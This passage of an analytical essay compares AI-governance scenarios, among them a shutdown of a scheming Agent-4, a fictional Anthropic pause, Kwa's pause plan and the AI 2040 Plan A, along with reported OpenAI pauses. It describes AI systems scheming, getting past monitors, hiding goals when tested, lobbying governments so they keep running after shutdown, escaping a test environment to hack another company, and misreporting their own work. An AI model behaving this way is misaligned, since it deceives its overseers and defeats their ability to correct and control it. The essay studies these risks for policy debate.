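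The White House decides it can't let an AI that is "more likely than not to be misaligned" keep operating, and the President orders OpenBrain to terminate every running copy of Agent-4. Elara-3 may continue under very strict controls while experts keep testing it. For the first time, the United States seriously considers a joint pause with China and starts spending heavily on ways to verify one.

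### Why this government can afford to stop

Officials in the AI Futures Project's variant face the same dilemma as the committee in AI 2027, but they can switch off Agent-4 and keep racing with Elara-3.

Suppose again that an AI takeover would be ten times as bad as losing the lead, so the threshold for stopping is a one in ten chance that Agent-4 is scheming. If a second company can supply a safe replacement, Elara-3, and this reduces the chance of losing the lead from certainty to one in four, the threshold falls to one in 40. If Elara-3 might be misaligned too, officials should switch to it if Agent-4 is more likely to be misaligned by more than 2.5 percentage points.

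On these numbers, the mutual test only has to show which AI is safer, and ambiguous results can do that without proving anything about Agent-4. The President also looks less cautious than his order suggests. Under a rule of shutting down an AI only when it is more likely than not to be misaligned, one with a 40% chance of being misaligned would keep running, even if a much safer one were available.

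Other details in the variant lend some support to this explanation. Agent-4 reasons that the United States and China had less to lose by giving it up because only they had a viable alternative. China has stolen a copy, and most of its experts, who have seen the published test results, lean towards thinking Agent-4 is the better aligned of the two American models. DeepCent freezes its copies anyway, partly because they might sabotage the company and partly because its own AI is now nearly as capable. Meanwhile, more than a dozen countries without a comparable AI start using Agent-4 despite American warnings. Governments in this story give up Agent-4 when they can replace it, almost regardless of how dangerous they think it is. This pattern is only the author applying one idea consistently, so it can't show that real states would behave this way, but it does identify the assumption that needs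 testing.

Close rivals make the companies themselves less willing to pause. After the hospital deaths, NeuroMorph retrains its model and can't rule out that the misalignment has become subtler, but it uses the new model internally because OpenBrain is pulling ahead. AI company employees who called for tools to slow development in July 2026 cited the same "intense competitive pressure", according to Axios. A government can stop one company much more easily than all of them, because it cares about the country's lead, which survives if another American company has a good AI. If Elara-3 had looked as bad as Agent-4, the President would have faced the same choice as in AI 2027.

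### After the shutdown

The order sets the United States back more than officials expected. In early November the country falls behind China for the first time. Washington doesn't know that Agent-4 helped China steal it and has since helped DeepCent catch up. American intelligence sees only that DeepCent suddenly has a much better model.

The President responds by concentrating the country's computing power in one company, and has to choose whether OpenBrain or Elaris should lead. Elara-3 looks more trustworthy the longer experts test it, while tests of Agent-3 suggest that it may also be misaligned. OpenBrain's safety team wanted to bring back Agent-3 in AI 2027, so that fallback might have been less safe than they hoped. The President uses the Defense Production Act to sell most of OpenBrain's computing power to Elaris. The AI Futures Project puts Elaris's workforce at over 300,000 automated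 researchers and has the company devote 20% of its computing power to alignment and control, compared with the 3% OpenBrain had been devoting.

In AI 2027's slowdown ending, the government uses the same law to give OpenBrain its competitors' computing power. Here, OpenBrain loses most of its own after someone leaks a memo describing its safety researchers' concerns. Other companies could respond by building safer models or by preventing their researchers from writing such memos. The merger also makes it hard for the President to do this again, because no strong American competitor would be left to test or replace Elara-3 if it later showed signs of scheming.

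The White House then creates an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders to decide everything important to national security. In AI 2027, this committee already exists when the decision about Agent-4 comes up, and it makes that decision. In this scenario the committee is formed after the decision, so the shutdown doesn't depend on persuading OpenBrain's executives.

After America shuts Agent-4 down, copies survive abroad. Agent-4 offers itself to dozens of governments, telling them that Washington rejected it for refusing to serve American dominance. The President threatens to restrict trade with any country that runs it and to expel that country's diplomats. He also offers to share 15% of America's AI computing power, and access to Elara-3, with countries that let American inspectors check their large data centres for Agent-4. America opens its own data centres to inspection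 in return.

America's closest allies get seats on the Oversight Committee: the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), Japan, South Korea, Germany, France and Israel. They can vote only on certain high-stakes decisions, such as anything that might give America a decisive advantage in a global conflict, while Americans keep sole control of most daily decisions about AI development. This is far more than allies get in AI 2027, where they discover that OpenBrain has been showing them obsolete models. But the offer comes after the shutdown, when America needs their help to isolate the countries that host Agent-4. Russia, Iran, Brazil, India and Pakistan are among those that refuse inspections.

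On 4 December, Iranian drones hit an Elaris data centre in the United Arab Emirates. Iran says it will keep attacking until America halts its AI progress, and Russia and China warn that further progress could justify a nuclear response. The United States destroys much of Iran's drone infrastructure but goes no further. American officials had been considering a pause in October as a precaution. Now, under threat of war, the United States signs a treaty with China and a handful of other countries by the end of December. The treaty shuts down about 90% of the world's AI computing power for the first few months, because less disruptive ways of verifying a halt aren't ready.

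The treaty also has a secret part, which only the highest levels of the American government know about. The AIs have agreed among themselves that Agent-4 and its Chinese ally will eventually get three quarters of space, and Elara-3 will get the remaining quarter on behalf of America and its allies. Humans keep the Earth, which is much better than AI 2027's race ending, but two misaligned AIs get most of space. Veld finds it hard to predict whether such a deal would hold, and chose a version where it does largely because that was easier to model.

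### The deaths, the rival or the competence

In a commentary for the AI Futures Project, Veld attributes most of the divergence from AI 2027 to two effects of close competition. Companies release powerful models sooner, which "wakes up" the public and the government, and there is a larger number of different AIs, which makes it more likely that at least one is aligned. Veld gives little weight to the most obvious effect, that companies cut corners on safety, because AI 2027's OpenBrain already spent so little on it.

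The hospital deaths are an example of the first effect, since they push Congress to pass the testing law and prepare officials to take the memo seriously. But the President orders the mutual test himself, and his order separately obliges the companies to hand over memories and logs, so he probably did not need the new law. The deaths may have a larger effect through NeuroMorph, which raises the share of its computing power that it spends on safety from 4% to 9%. Elaris uses the resulting research to build Elara-3. Until then, Elaris had kept its AI's reasoning in text that humans could read, because its earlier attempts at a faster, unreadable form had made bad behaviour harder to catch.

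A rival that is one month behind would help the President only if its AI were trustworthy, and that depends on the assumption that alignment is slightly easier. Veld admits that Elaris succeeds partly because Veld is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the team. One reader of the AI Futures Project's blog doubted that Elara-3 would be so well aligned. If the reader is right, competition would not give the President a safe alternative.

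The assumed competence has a narrower role, which is to ensure that someone orders the test, accepts an uncertain answer and acts on it within weeks. A President who trusted OpenBrain's assurances, as the President in AI 2027 does in August, could have had Elara-3 available and never used it to evaluate Agent-4. Of the three assumptions, the trustworthy rival probably matters most, because with it the US would lose so little by stopping that a government needs only moderate competence to do it. Without Elara-3, a President would have to risk the whole American lead on ambiguous evidence to give the order.

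Some of the government's later competence comes from Elara-3. Veld argues that governments advised by an honest AI act more and more effectively, while those that consult Agent-4 make increasingly poor decisions. Elara-3 also benefits from telling the truth, because false stories eventually reveal inconsistencies. Misaligned AIs benefit from being able to break laws and do harm without asking anyone's permission. The mutual test illustrates this contest, as the honest AI reaches the right answer but the dishonest one still confuses the judges.

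### Doubts about the officials

The harshest reader, commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog, thought that the public and the government wouldn't care. This reader cited polls that ranked AI as the least important issue, and doubted that four hospital deaths would get even the single day of news that a terror attack gets. The reader thought it would take something like 10,000 accidental deaths to change politics as much as Veld imagines, and that the likely result would then be a crude general slowdown. Veld replied that job losses and everyday contact with powerful AI would also contribute to the change, and that the most drastic measures come from the White House, which hears directly from defence and intelligence agencies that tend to be ahead of Congress and the public. This reply defends the shutdown order better than it defends the testing law. Veld also puts a lot of probability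 on the reader's view that the real response would be inadequate or misguided.

Others doubted particular steps. One thought officials would not understand the technical threat well enough to act on it. Another asked the AI Futures Project whether a merger of two top AI companies would violate antitrust law, an issue that doesn't come up when Elaris absorbs NeuroMorph. A third called the shutdown "theater", arguing that the US government never destroys a weapon this powerful and would secretly keep Agent-4 for offensive hacking. This is possible in the story, because the President orders OpenBrain to terminate the running copies but nobody mentions deleting the weights. In China, DeepCent quietly keeps the weights of its stolen copy in case it changes its mind.

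The treaty also drew questions, including why other countries would trust a deal in which America gives up its advantage. Veld answered that they would be suspicious but sign anyway, because the alternatives are war or American dominance and all the AIs are urging them to accept. Because the AIs push for the treaty, it is weak evidence about diplomacy between humans. In the commentary, Veld describes trying two other endings that ran into problems, and being surprised to end up so close to AI 2027's slowdown ending. Veld doesn't know whether the resemblance reveals something about the world or just a lack of imagination.

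Kokotajlo likes the scenario, and concedes in the AI Futures Project's post that AI 2027's slowdown ending was flawed because Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies". He thinks the months of upheaval and the grand treaty that follows are a bit too fast and too optimistic, but he takes them seriously because similar things often happen in the team's tabletop exercises. He also suggests that the United States might have kept racing and won, or that a third world war might have broken out.

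The President's behaviour in December makes the first of those alternatives easy to believe. America has narrowly regained the lead, and its leaders, who increasingly trust Elara-3, are tempted to ignore the threats and continue. Elara-3 talks them out of it. In October they were willing to shut down an AI they distrusted while keeping another, but they are much less interested in stopping once they have an AI they trust.

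## One company pauses alone

The mock news report *Anthropic's Pause is the Most Expensive Alarm in Corporate History* covers the 48 hours after Anthropic announces, on Monday, 30 March 2026, that it will stop training new versions of its AI, Claude. The company gives no date for starting again. Nobody told it to stop, so governments only have to decide how to react, whereas Veld's President has to order OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down.

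Investors had valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February. Analysts now guess that the pause has cut that by $150–250 billion, though it's hard to tell because nobody wants to be the first to bid for its shares. Listed companies connected with AI also lose more than $800 billion in value. Ruby's argument rests on these losses. The fictional reporter writes that a reasonable person could still disagree with people who fear AI, but could no longer dismiss them without explaining why a company would pay so much to stop.

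Two months later, the real Anthropic made much the same argument against pausing alone that Ruby had written the story to answer. According to the Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026), the company revived the idea of a pause on 4 June because it was concerned that humans could lose control of self-improving AI. A LessWrong post, *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, describes the company as arguing that a pause is needed but that it can't pause alone, because other developers are less cautious. In Ruby's story, Anthropic's head of policy takes the opposite view, saying that pausing creates "the political conditions for an international agreement" rather than handing the lead to China.

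### Two days of official reactions

The White House doesn't react to the pause. Ruby describes only its earlier position, which was to win the race with light regulation, and mentions a White House memo that stopped a Utah bill that would have required AI companies to publish safety plans. The pause may make it somewhat easier for Republicans who worry about AI to speak up, though the White House has pressured them to keep quiet.

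This is a large gap. In AI 2027 and Veld's variant, the executive branch has more say than any other part of government over what happens to Agent-4, and it would have the most influence over whether OpenAI and Google carried on after Anthropic stopped. One commenter also criticized the post for omitting Anthropic's real contract dispute with the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department). An administration already fighting the company might well doubt its motives for pausing.

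Congress is friendlier to the pause. Five days before the announcement, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had introduced a bill to halt the construction of AI data centres, which some Democratic senators had ridiculed. Within two days of the pause, the bill gains three co-sponsors in the Senate and five in the House, and Washington expects hearings with Anthropic's leaders. The reporter admits that the numbers are modest, and eight more supporters out of 535 members of Congress would not bring a bill close to passing.

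Most of the activity is outside the United States. The UN Secretary-General wants to turn a July meeting on AI in Geneva into an emergency session of ministers. The European Union speeds up a review of its rules for the most advanced models. Britain, France, Germany, Canada and South Korea jointly call for emergency negotiations on a binding international framework. China's foreign ministry expresses "deep concern" and asks for more cooperation through the UN. The reporter concedes that China might say this whether or not it meant to slow down, but thinks it would negotiate if the United States changed its position.

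Governments respond with statements, offers and invitations, but none of them restricts a company or gives anything up. Britain's AI Security Institute probably makes the most useful offer, which is to verify Anthropic's concerns, because its findings could change what other governments believe. Anthropic's competitors don't pause. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, congratulates the company and invites its staff to work for him, while Google DeepMind says it hasn't seen anything as worrying in its own models.

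Thomas Kwa, commenting on *Anthropic's Pause is the Most Expensive Alarm in Corporate History*, pointed out that even in this story the world doesn't seem to be on track for rules that would stop OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Kwa's impression is that China mostly doesn't believe AI could cause human extinction and mainly wants to be free of American export controls, and that developing countries would be confused. Ruby found this plausible but asked for evidence, and remarked that people seem to assume China would refuse without trying to talk to it. Neither offered evidence about what China would do.

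Kwa also expected Anthropic's safety research to more or less collapse, because the company could no longer afford the computing power. Ruby guessed that research on existing models would cost far less than large training runs, but that Anthropic's products might keep the company going for only six to 12 months. If so, governments responding to the pause might not reach a binding international agreement in time, because negotiating one could easily take more than a year. By then, Anthropic might have run out of money or gone back to training.

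### What a costly pause can prove

The fictional Anthropic officially admits only that its safety techniques are inadequate. One anonymous source tells the reporter that the newest model follows its written principles only on the surface, and that attempts to change its underlying drives have failed. Another says that the weaker AIs Anthropic uses to monitor the model no longer work, because it can phrase things to get past them. The reporter can't confirm either account.

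The harshest commenter on *Anthropic's Pause is the Most Expensive Alarm in Corporate History* thought the real company would never stop like this. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that if future models turned out to be very dangerous, developing compelling evidence of the danger would be essential. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since said that much more significant action would depend on stronger evidence of "imminent, concrete danger". The commenter inferred that Anthropic would pause only if something specific had scared it, and that it would expect the same thing to scare other specialists. It would have to be careful about what it published, since the details might help somebody else build the same thing. But most of a pause's safety benefit would come from convincing other companies and governments, which a vague statement can't do.

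The commenter cites the OpenAI board's removal of Altman in 2023 as a precedent. The board said he had not been consistently candid but gave the public few details, and he returned to his job within days.

A loss of $200 billion is good evidence that Anthropic's leaders believe what they are saying, but much weaker evidence that they are right, which officials would need to believe before restraining anyone else. The loss also doesn't rule out other motives. In the story, the business professor Scott Galloway suspects that Anthropic wants slow, complicated regulations that would lock in its advantage. The size of the loss makes this hard to believe, but an official who disliked the company would need little more reason to ignore it.

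Ruby accepted much of this criticism. Ruby's idea was that Anthropic hoped to resume training eventually and was keeping to its habit of saying little about its strategy. But the company could then have stopped training without announcing it. Ruby suggested that it might have feared leaks, or that senior employees might have forced it to act, and admitted that the pause needed a better motive than the story gives. Ruby still doubted that Anthropic would become more open, because many conversations with its employees end in "I can't talk about that". If that's correct, the vague announcement is one of the more realistic parts of the story, and the warm welcome it gets from five governments is one of the least realistic.

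Ruby still thought any one of the official reactions was plausible, but not all of them so quickly. Ruby also put the chance of adequate legislation below 50%, assuming the world was already making significant efforts to legislate, so the overall chance must be lower. For example, if a pause had a 50% chance of setting off such efforts, it would have less than a 25% chance of producing adequate laws that way.

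That could still be enough to justify pausing. Suppose a cautious company reduces the chance of an AI takeover by two percentage points if it stays in the race, and good worldwide rules would reduce it by 20. Pausing alone would then be better if it raised the chance of those rules by more than ten points. A critic of pausing alone could argue that governments wouldn't move that much, or that having a careful company in front is worth more than two points. Both positions are reasonable, but they differ from the claim that a pause would achieve nothing. Ruby claimed only that a pause would be a very significant event, and granted that people could debate whether its effects would be better than winning.

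### Kwa's version

One reader said the story made a lone pause seem less plausible, and concluded that people who want one need a more specific plan than convincing a company that safety matters and hoping it one day pauses. Kwa had sketched such a plan in the comments on *Anthropic's Pause is the Most Expensive Alarm in Corporate History*. In that plan, Anthropic runs out of fixes to try, then puts a lot of effort into explaining that neither it nor anyone else can build AI safely.

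Kwa starts from three reasons Anthropic has had for thinking its models are safe: they aren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe by themselves, they have no inclination to, and the company could catch them if they tried. Each is supposed to work without the others, so Anthropic would need evidence that at least two had failed at the same time. In Kwa's scenario, Anthropic's best model, Agent-2.5, is superhuman on every hacking test and keeps finding weaknesses in the company's own code. It has coherent, dangerous goals, and it reasons in a form humans can't read, which defeats the monitoring. Anthropic's safety researchers verify all of this and expect the next model to be worse.

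Anthropic is two months ahead of its rivals. As Kwa reads the company's published safety policy, it has to delay development until it has a strong argument that it has contained the risk, or until it has used up its lead. It is losing perhaps $2 billion of its value every day, so it begins with the cheapest fixes:

- It adjusts the model's internal activity directly.
- It has three copies of an older model watch every copy of Agent-2.5, which quadruples the running cost. Agent-2.5 keeps breaking the tool that translates its reasoning.
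- It trains the model to drop the bad goals that researchers have seen, but the improvement doesn't carry over to other situations.
- It repeats part of the training with new data meant to make the model better behaved. The results are inconclusive, because the model can recognise tests and might be hiding a subtler problem.
- It trains a model that reasons readably and leaves hacking out of the training data, which doesn't work either.

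After three weeks, 40% of the company is working on the crisis. When only a month of the lead remains, everyone is eager to patch one of the inconclusive versions and release it. Kwa thinks such an optimistic company would find it very hard to conclude that another month of research wouldn't be enough. Amodei then decides to pause indefinitely, even if the company loses its lead, and to announce the pause immediately to put as much pressure as possible on other companies. The safety policy doesn't require an indefinite pause and would let Anthropic resume once its rivals caught up, so the most important step still depends on one executive. At Kwa's rate, the company has already lost about $60 billion.

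Through back channels, Anthropic learns that other companies have seen worrying signs of misalignment in their own models. It has Britain's AI Security Institute, the nonprofit evaluator METR and others review its evidence, then tells the other leading developers, at their industry body, that their newest models are misaligned in a way that no known technique can fix or even measure. Demonstrations show that the model is close to permanently escaping human control. Amodei, someone from the British institute and ideally Altman take a draft policy to Congress and argue that the government should force every company to pause. A week later, Amodei tells the United Nations that the policy would be in other countries' interest even if they don't quite believe that AI could wipe out humanity.

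Officials can do more in Kwa's scenario than in Ruby's because they have better evidence. Ruby's officials have to decide whether to trust a company that won't explain itself, and the obvious way to avoid deciding is to express concern. Kwa's officials can ask experts who don't work for Anthropic, and they have a specific proposal to accept or reject.

They also know that other companies have the same problem. If only Anthropic's model were dangerous, Washington could let Anthropic stop and rely on OpenAI, much as Veld's President gives up Agent-4 because Elara-3 is available. Kwa removes that option by having the other companies find the same problem. This makes a general pause easier to justify, but the pause would also set the United States back more, because it would have no trustworthy model to continue with. A government that cared mostly about China might respond to the same briefing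 by keeping the results secret and carrying on. Kwa doesn't discuss this possibility, and the President doesn't appear in this version either.

Kwa cautiously concludes that, with political support built up in this way, it would be "at least on the table" for governments to act sensibly instead of passing random measures against AI or making empty gestures. Kwa's account ends before Congress votes. The reader who had asked for a more specific plan found this version more plausible than Ruby's, though still a bit surprisingly positive. The reader especially liked the idea that companies would find out about misalignment in each other's models. Since back channels might not work, the reader suggested a button that chief executives could press if they weren't worried enough to pause alone but would discuss pausing together. If two or more pressed it, the system would put them in touch.

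The biggest weakness in Kwa's version is how strong the evidence is. Agent-2.5 can recognise tests and might be hiding subtler goals, yet researchers verify that it is dangerous and demonstrate this to politicians. In AI 2027 and in Veld's variant, Agent-4 leaves only ambiguous evidence before the decision. If Anthropic had only evidence like that to take to Congress, the reception might be closer to what Ruby's critics expect. A plan like Kwa's probably works best with a model that is dangerous but not yet good at hiding it.

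### OpenAI withholds a model

No leading AI company has done what the fictional Anthropic does. OpenAI took a smaller step when it cancelled the October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, as it confirmed on 28 September 2026. Zeff (2026) reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely to push ahead without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

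OpenAI was more specific than the fictional Anthropic but claimed much less. It said that one model fell short of the company's standards, which doesn't imply that other companies should stop.

Officials don't seem to have done much publicly about OpenAI's decision to shelve the model. IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) and the Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* mention no government statement or action in response. Officials may have talked to the company privately, but they had little reason to intervene, since OpenAI wasn't asking them for anything and had released an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, that same month.

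Cancelling a release is a much weaker step than halting development. OpenAI cancelled a product update and, according to Zeff, turned to improving the safety of future models that it expected to be even more capable. Rivals might win some customers, but OpenAI didn't have to stop the research that keeps it ahead. A government that wants its companies to win the race can easily accept a cancelled release.

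Pausing releases does little about the danger in these scenarios. The Milwaukee Sun reported that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told reporters the company wants its development to be safe internally too, but has "an extremely high bar" for what it ships to users. In AI 2027, Agent-4 is dangerous because of the work it does inside OpenBrain, and it could still design Agent-5 there even if the company never released it to customers.

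OpenAI had come closer to a safety pause the month before. In July, two of its models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that provides open-source AI tools. Then, in early August, OpenAI found that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a different model still in development. OpenAI told Axios that it had paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). *OpenAI Pauses Some Work on New AI Model Over Cybersecurity Concerns* (Li, 2026) called this one of the first times a developer had publicly held back a model's development over security.

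On 18 August OpenAI went further, acknowledging in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* (2026) lists the measures the company took. It paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it used smaller runs to gather evidence about how the models behaved. It also suspended research that let its most advanced models run code or use the internet, and later resumed some of it under tighter controls.

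This resembles the first few weeks of Kwa's story, when Anthropic uses a delay to look for fixes and intends to continue afterward. The fixes also needed less computing power than Kwa imagined. Altman estimated that monitoring would add roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models, while Kwa's story uses three older models for every new one, which adds 300%.

In August, unlike in September, a politician had asked for a slowdown. TechSpot reports that Sanders had written to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta about a week earlier, threatening Senate action against companies that didn't slow down, and raises the question of how much this influenced OpenAI. It's hard to tell, because OpenAI had restricted work on Astra a few days before Sanders made the threat public on 10 August, and it never said when the wider slowdown began. In Ruby's story, Sanders wins support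 because a company has paused, whereas in reality Sanders put pressure on companies after their AIs had broken into other organisations' systems, and OpenAI announced the wider pause afterwards. This fits the view that visible evidence moves politicians more than a company's sacrifice does, but a letter from one senator who already criticised the industry is weak support for it.

Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that by September Altman was talking about a voluntary pause coordinated with rival companies. OpenAI still planned to build more capable models when it made its own two decisions, so officials who wanted America to stay ahead could leave those decisions to the company. Neither decision therefore showed how Washington would treat a company that stopped alone with no date for resuming.

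## Governments that agree to slow down together

In *AI 2040: Plan A*, the American and Chinese governments agree in 2029 to hold back all their companies together, so no company has to decide whether to pause alone. The agreement delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The governments act because the race is getting out of hand, so the slowdown doesn't depend on anyone catching a particular AI scheming.

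### How the two governments get there

In the scenario, Congress acts first, with the AI Transparency Act of 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, told Lawfare in August 2026 that the act is useful but doesn't change the race. The size of the industry makes a bigger difference. Kokotajlo thinks that even if current trends slow down, AI companies could be spending more on data centres by 2028 than the United States spends on its military. AI dominates that year's presidential election, and the candidates have to say what they would do about it. The winner, whom the scenario doesn't name, carries out the policy they campaigned on, so they have a mandate from voters that AI 2027's Oversight Committee never had.

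Officials also experience several "Mythos moments", shocks like the one Anthropic's Mythos model caused in 2026. According to Astral Codex Ten, these convince them that they have no control over AI as long as the race continues. Their analysts still insist that China would gain a dangerous advantage if America slowed down alone, so the President proposes that the two countries regulate AI jointly. China has similar worries about speed, social disruption and extinction, and because it is losing the race, an enforced tie would improve its position.

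*Total research transparency would be nice* describes the first agreement as a crude stopgap that the governments put together in a rush and then build into a sturdier system. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Kokotajlo compares this to America's alliance with the Soviet Union in the Second World War. Hundreds of officials on each side would be in constant contact, as they were then, even while the Soviets were spying on the Manhattan Project.

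Once the deal holds, the companies have to give up their secrets. All new research and training takes place in data centres where inspectors from America, China and perhaps neutral countries log what happens, and the world can read the results. Customers' conversations with chatbots stay private and run in separate data centres, where slow connections between the chips would make training a new model very inefficient. Companies such as OpenAI and Alibaba continue to train and sell AI below a limit on its abilities, which America and China raise in step. In the mid-2030s the two countries stop raising the limit at about the level of the best human experts, and use AIs of that level to work on alignment. Rodriguez and Cox note that this pause can continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved.

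An agreement between governments to limit AI capabilities would remove most of the competitive disadvantage of a safety pause. A company that switched off a system like Agent-4 might lose some customers, but its rivals couldn't exceed the limit while it investigated.

It's less clear who would make a company stop if it didn't want to. The post *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the plan explains in detail how governments would see all computing, but barely explains how they would decide what to permit. Kokotajlo's case for openness is a partial answer. If the research is public, outside experts can object to a risky method as soon as a company tries it, and nobody has to rely on a regulator that might lack expertise or be captured by the industry. Nor would it have taken a whistleblower to reveal OpenBrain's safety memo. But the memo was inconclusive, and two governments could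 disagree about evidence like that as easily as ten committee members did.

### Why officials think they can afford it

America can safely slow down only if China can't use the time to race in secret. Few companies design AI chips, few factories make them, and most existing chips sit in enormous data centres that are hard to hide. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two countries could track down 98.5% of existing chips. Astral Codex Ten says the team then assumed the worst case, in which China hides the other 1.5% and uses them to train the most dangerous military AI it can. The team calculated that this would take more than a decade to give China a decisive advantage. If that is right, officials don't have to trust China or catch every violation.

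The equipment for monitoring data centres would take another one to two years to develop and would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. The estimate for secret projects is less certain. *Additional research for Plan A* says that team members had different intuitions about such projects and remain substantially uncertain.

Officials would also worry about what happens if the deal breaks down. The world would have far more computing power by then, so a new race would be faster. Kokotajlo guesses that ten times as much computing power makes AI research about three times as fast, so a hundred times as much makes it about ten times as fast. If the step from automated AI research to superintelligence would have taken a year in 2029, it would then take about five weeks. Tom Davidson, of the research group Forethought, calls this problem "dry tinder".

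Plan A makes the new data centres easy to destroy. Both governments get kill switches for all of them, so either can return the world to roughly the computing power it had when the deal began. In case somebody sabotages the switches, there is a backup that Kokotajlo calls very dumb, in which America builds its data centres in Mongolia and China builds its own in Canada. Each country could then seize the other's data centres quite easily, and the owners would presumably destroy their chips first.

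The switches can't undo the research, however. American companies will have spent years publishing their methods, and Chinese companies will have caught up, as the plan intends. Verification can therefore reassure officials that China won't win, but America will still lose its lead, which was about six months when Kokotajlo spoke to Lawfare.

Whether officials should accept that depends on how dangerous they think the AI they are racing to build would be. Suppose again that an AI takeover would be ten times as bad as losing the lead to China, and that a tie would be a third as bad as losing it. Even if America were otherwise certain to stay ahead, a deal would be worth signing if it lowered the chance of a takeover by more than about three percentage points. An official who thought a takeover was practically impossible would refuse to sign, however good the inspections were.

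### The plans the team likes less

The candidates in the scenario choose among five plans. The AI Futures Project describes four besides its own, and these would require very different actions from a government.

| Plan | What America does | What this requires of the state |
|---|---|---|
| D | Races to superintelligence at full speed | Almost nothing |
| C | Slows its own companies by a few months while staying ahead of China | Enough control over the companies to hold them back, and a good idea of how far behind China is |
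| B | Also slows China against its will, through export controls, cyber sabotage or military strikes | Effective sabotage and a willingness to risk war |
| A | Agrees with China on a verified, gradual increase in AI's abilities | Years of bargaining and inspection, and a willingness to accept a tie |
| S | Agrees with other countries to shut AI development down | Enough political will to maintain a ban for decades |

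Plan D is the default, and Kokotajlo says it was basically the companies' plan until the summer of 2026. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger thezvi describes Plan C as roughly the AI 2027 scenario with a bit more awareness. Under Plan C, the size of the lead limits how careful a government can be.

Plan S is close to what researchers at MIRI propose, an international agreement to prevent superintelligence until people can develop it safely. They accept that the agreement would give up America's lead, might expose sensitive information to inspectors and would be costly for industry and financial markets. The AI Futures Project doesn't recommend a full shutdown because it expects one to be unstable and hard to win support for. In the LessWrong discussion of the launch, however, a member of the project called Plan S a serious proposal that might even be better than Plan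 A.

Nate Soares of MIRI calls Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen. He doubts it would work as written, because he thinks people using AIs to work on alignment would probably settle on wrong answers and press ahead. But he thinks an attempt might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to switch to Plan S. The two groups agree on much of what governments should do first, which is to find and monitor the chips. They disagree mainly about whether it is safe to let AI reach the level of the best human experts.

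A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement pointed out that none of the five plans has the government take over the companies. In an election where candidates compete with increasingly dramatic ideas, nationalisation would be the easiest to explain. Kokotajlo has a good reason not to recommend it. He told Lawfare that if all the leading companies are in one country, they are a monopoly waiting to happen, because a government could nationalise them and leave one man in charge of all the AIs. That control may be exactly why a president would want to do it. Plan A needs a president who, at the height of public alarm, helps other countries catch up instead of taking control.

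### The authors' odds

The team doesn't expect the plan to happen. Rodriguez and Cox report that its members put the chance of Plan A, or something like it, at 5–20%. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, gives their range as 3–15%. Events in July may explain some of the difference. After OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, Kokotajlo raised the odds of Plan A, the recommended plan, from 15% to 18% and cut those of Plan D, the default, from 30% to 20%. By early August, Kokotajlo therefore thought Plan A almost as likely as Plan D, despite not expecting people to solve alignment in time.

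Kokotajlo estimates a roughly 15% chance of total catastrophe even if governments adopt Plan A, a risk he compares to playing Russian roulette with everyone. He still recommends the plan because every alternative looks worse to him.

### Whether both sides would sign

Friedman argues that the team has confused a shared interest with a bargain both sides could accept. America and China might both fear losing control of AI and still disagree about who stays ahead. To attract China, Plan A offers it American research and time to catch up, but these are the concessions Washington would find hardest to make. A deal that kept America in front would look to Beijing like containment. Inspections don't help either country decide whether a deal is worth making, because they only show whether the other is keeping its promises.

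Friedman also doubts that China will agree to slow down once it understands the stakes. Its leaders could understand the risks and still prefer weaker AI that they control to stronger AI that foreigners inspect. The Communist Party regards technological self-reliance as essential to its security and is poorly suited to disclosing work connected with its military.

One critic in thezvi's post thinks China might accept equality with America but never a deal that enshrined American superiority. If so, thezvi concedes, there are probably no terms that both sides could accept, because even a very wise and cooperative American government couldn't agree to equality without getting a lot in return. But thezvi also thinks both countries would have a great deal to gain. As thezvi points out, many peace agreements looked impossible until they were signed, though many other agreements that looked impossible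 turned out to be so.

Kokotajlo's better reply is that the lead is worth less than it seems. America accepted limits on nuclear weapons while it was ahead, and nuclear weapons are much less dangerous to their owner than AI. A country's warheads are very unlikely to turn on it, and a president can't use them to win a domestic political struggle. Kokotajlo thinks superintelligence could turn on its owner and could be used to win such a struggle, so Americans would have reasons to want a deal even if China didn't exist. If officials believe this, most of Friedman's bargaining problem goes away, because they would be giving up something they were afraid to have. If they don't, Friedman is probably right. The disagreement is largely about whether officials will come to share the team's view of AI, and Plan A assumes that American officials do.

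Friedman also criticises what the scenario assumes governments can do. In the scenario, an alarmed President quickly gets companies, data centres and foreign inspectors to follow a single plan. In reality, Congress writes the laws and controls the money, courts hear claims about property, and treaties need the Senate's consent. Friedman thinks Plan A suddenly gives America China's power to direct industry and makes China as open to auditors as America.

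### Whether the deal would last

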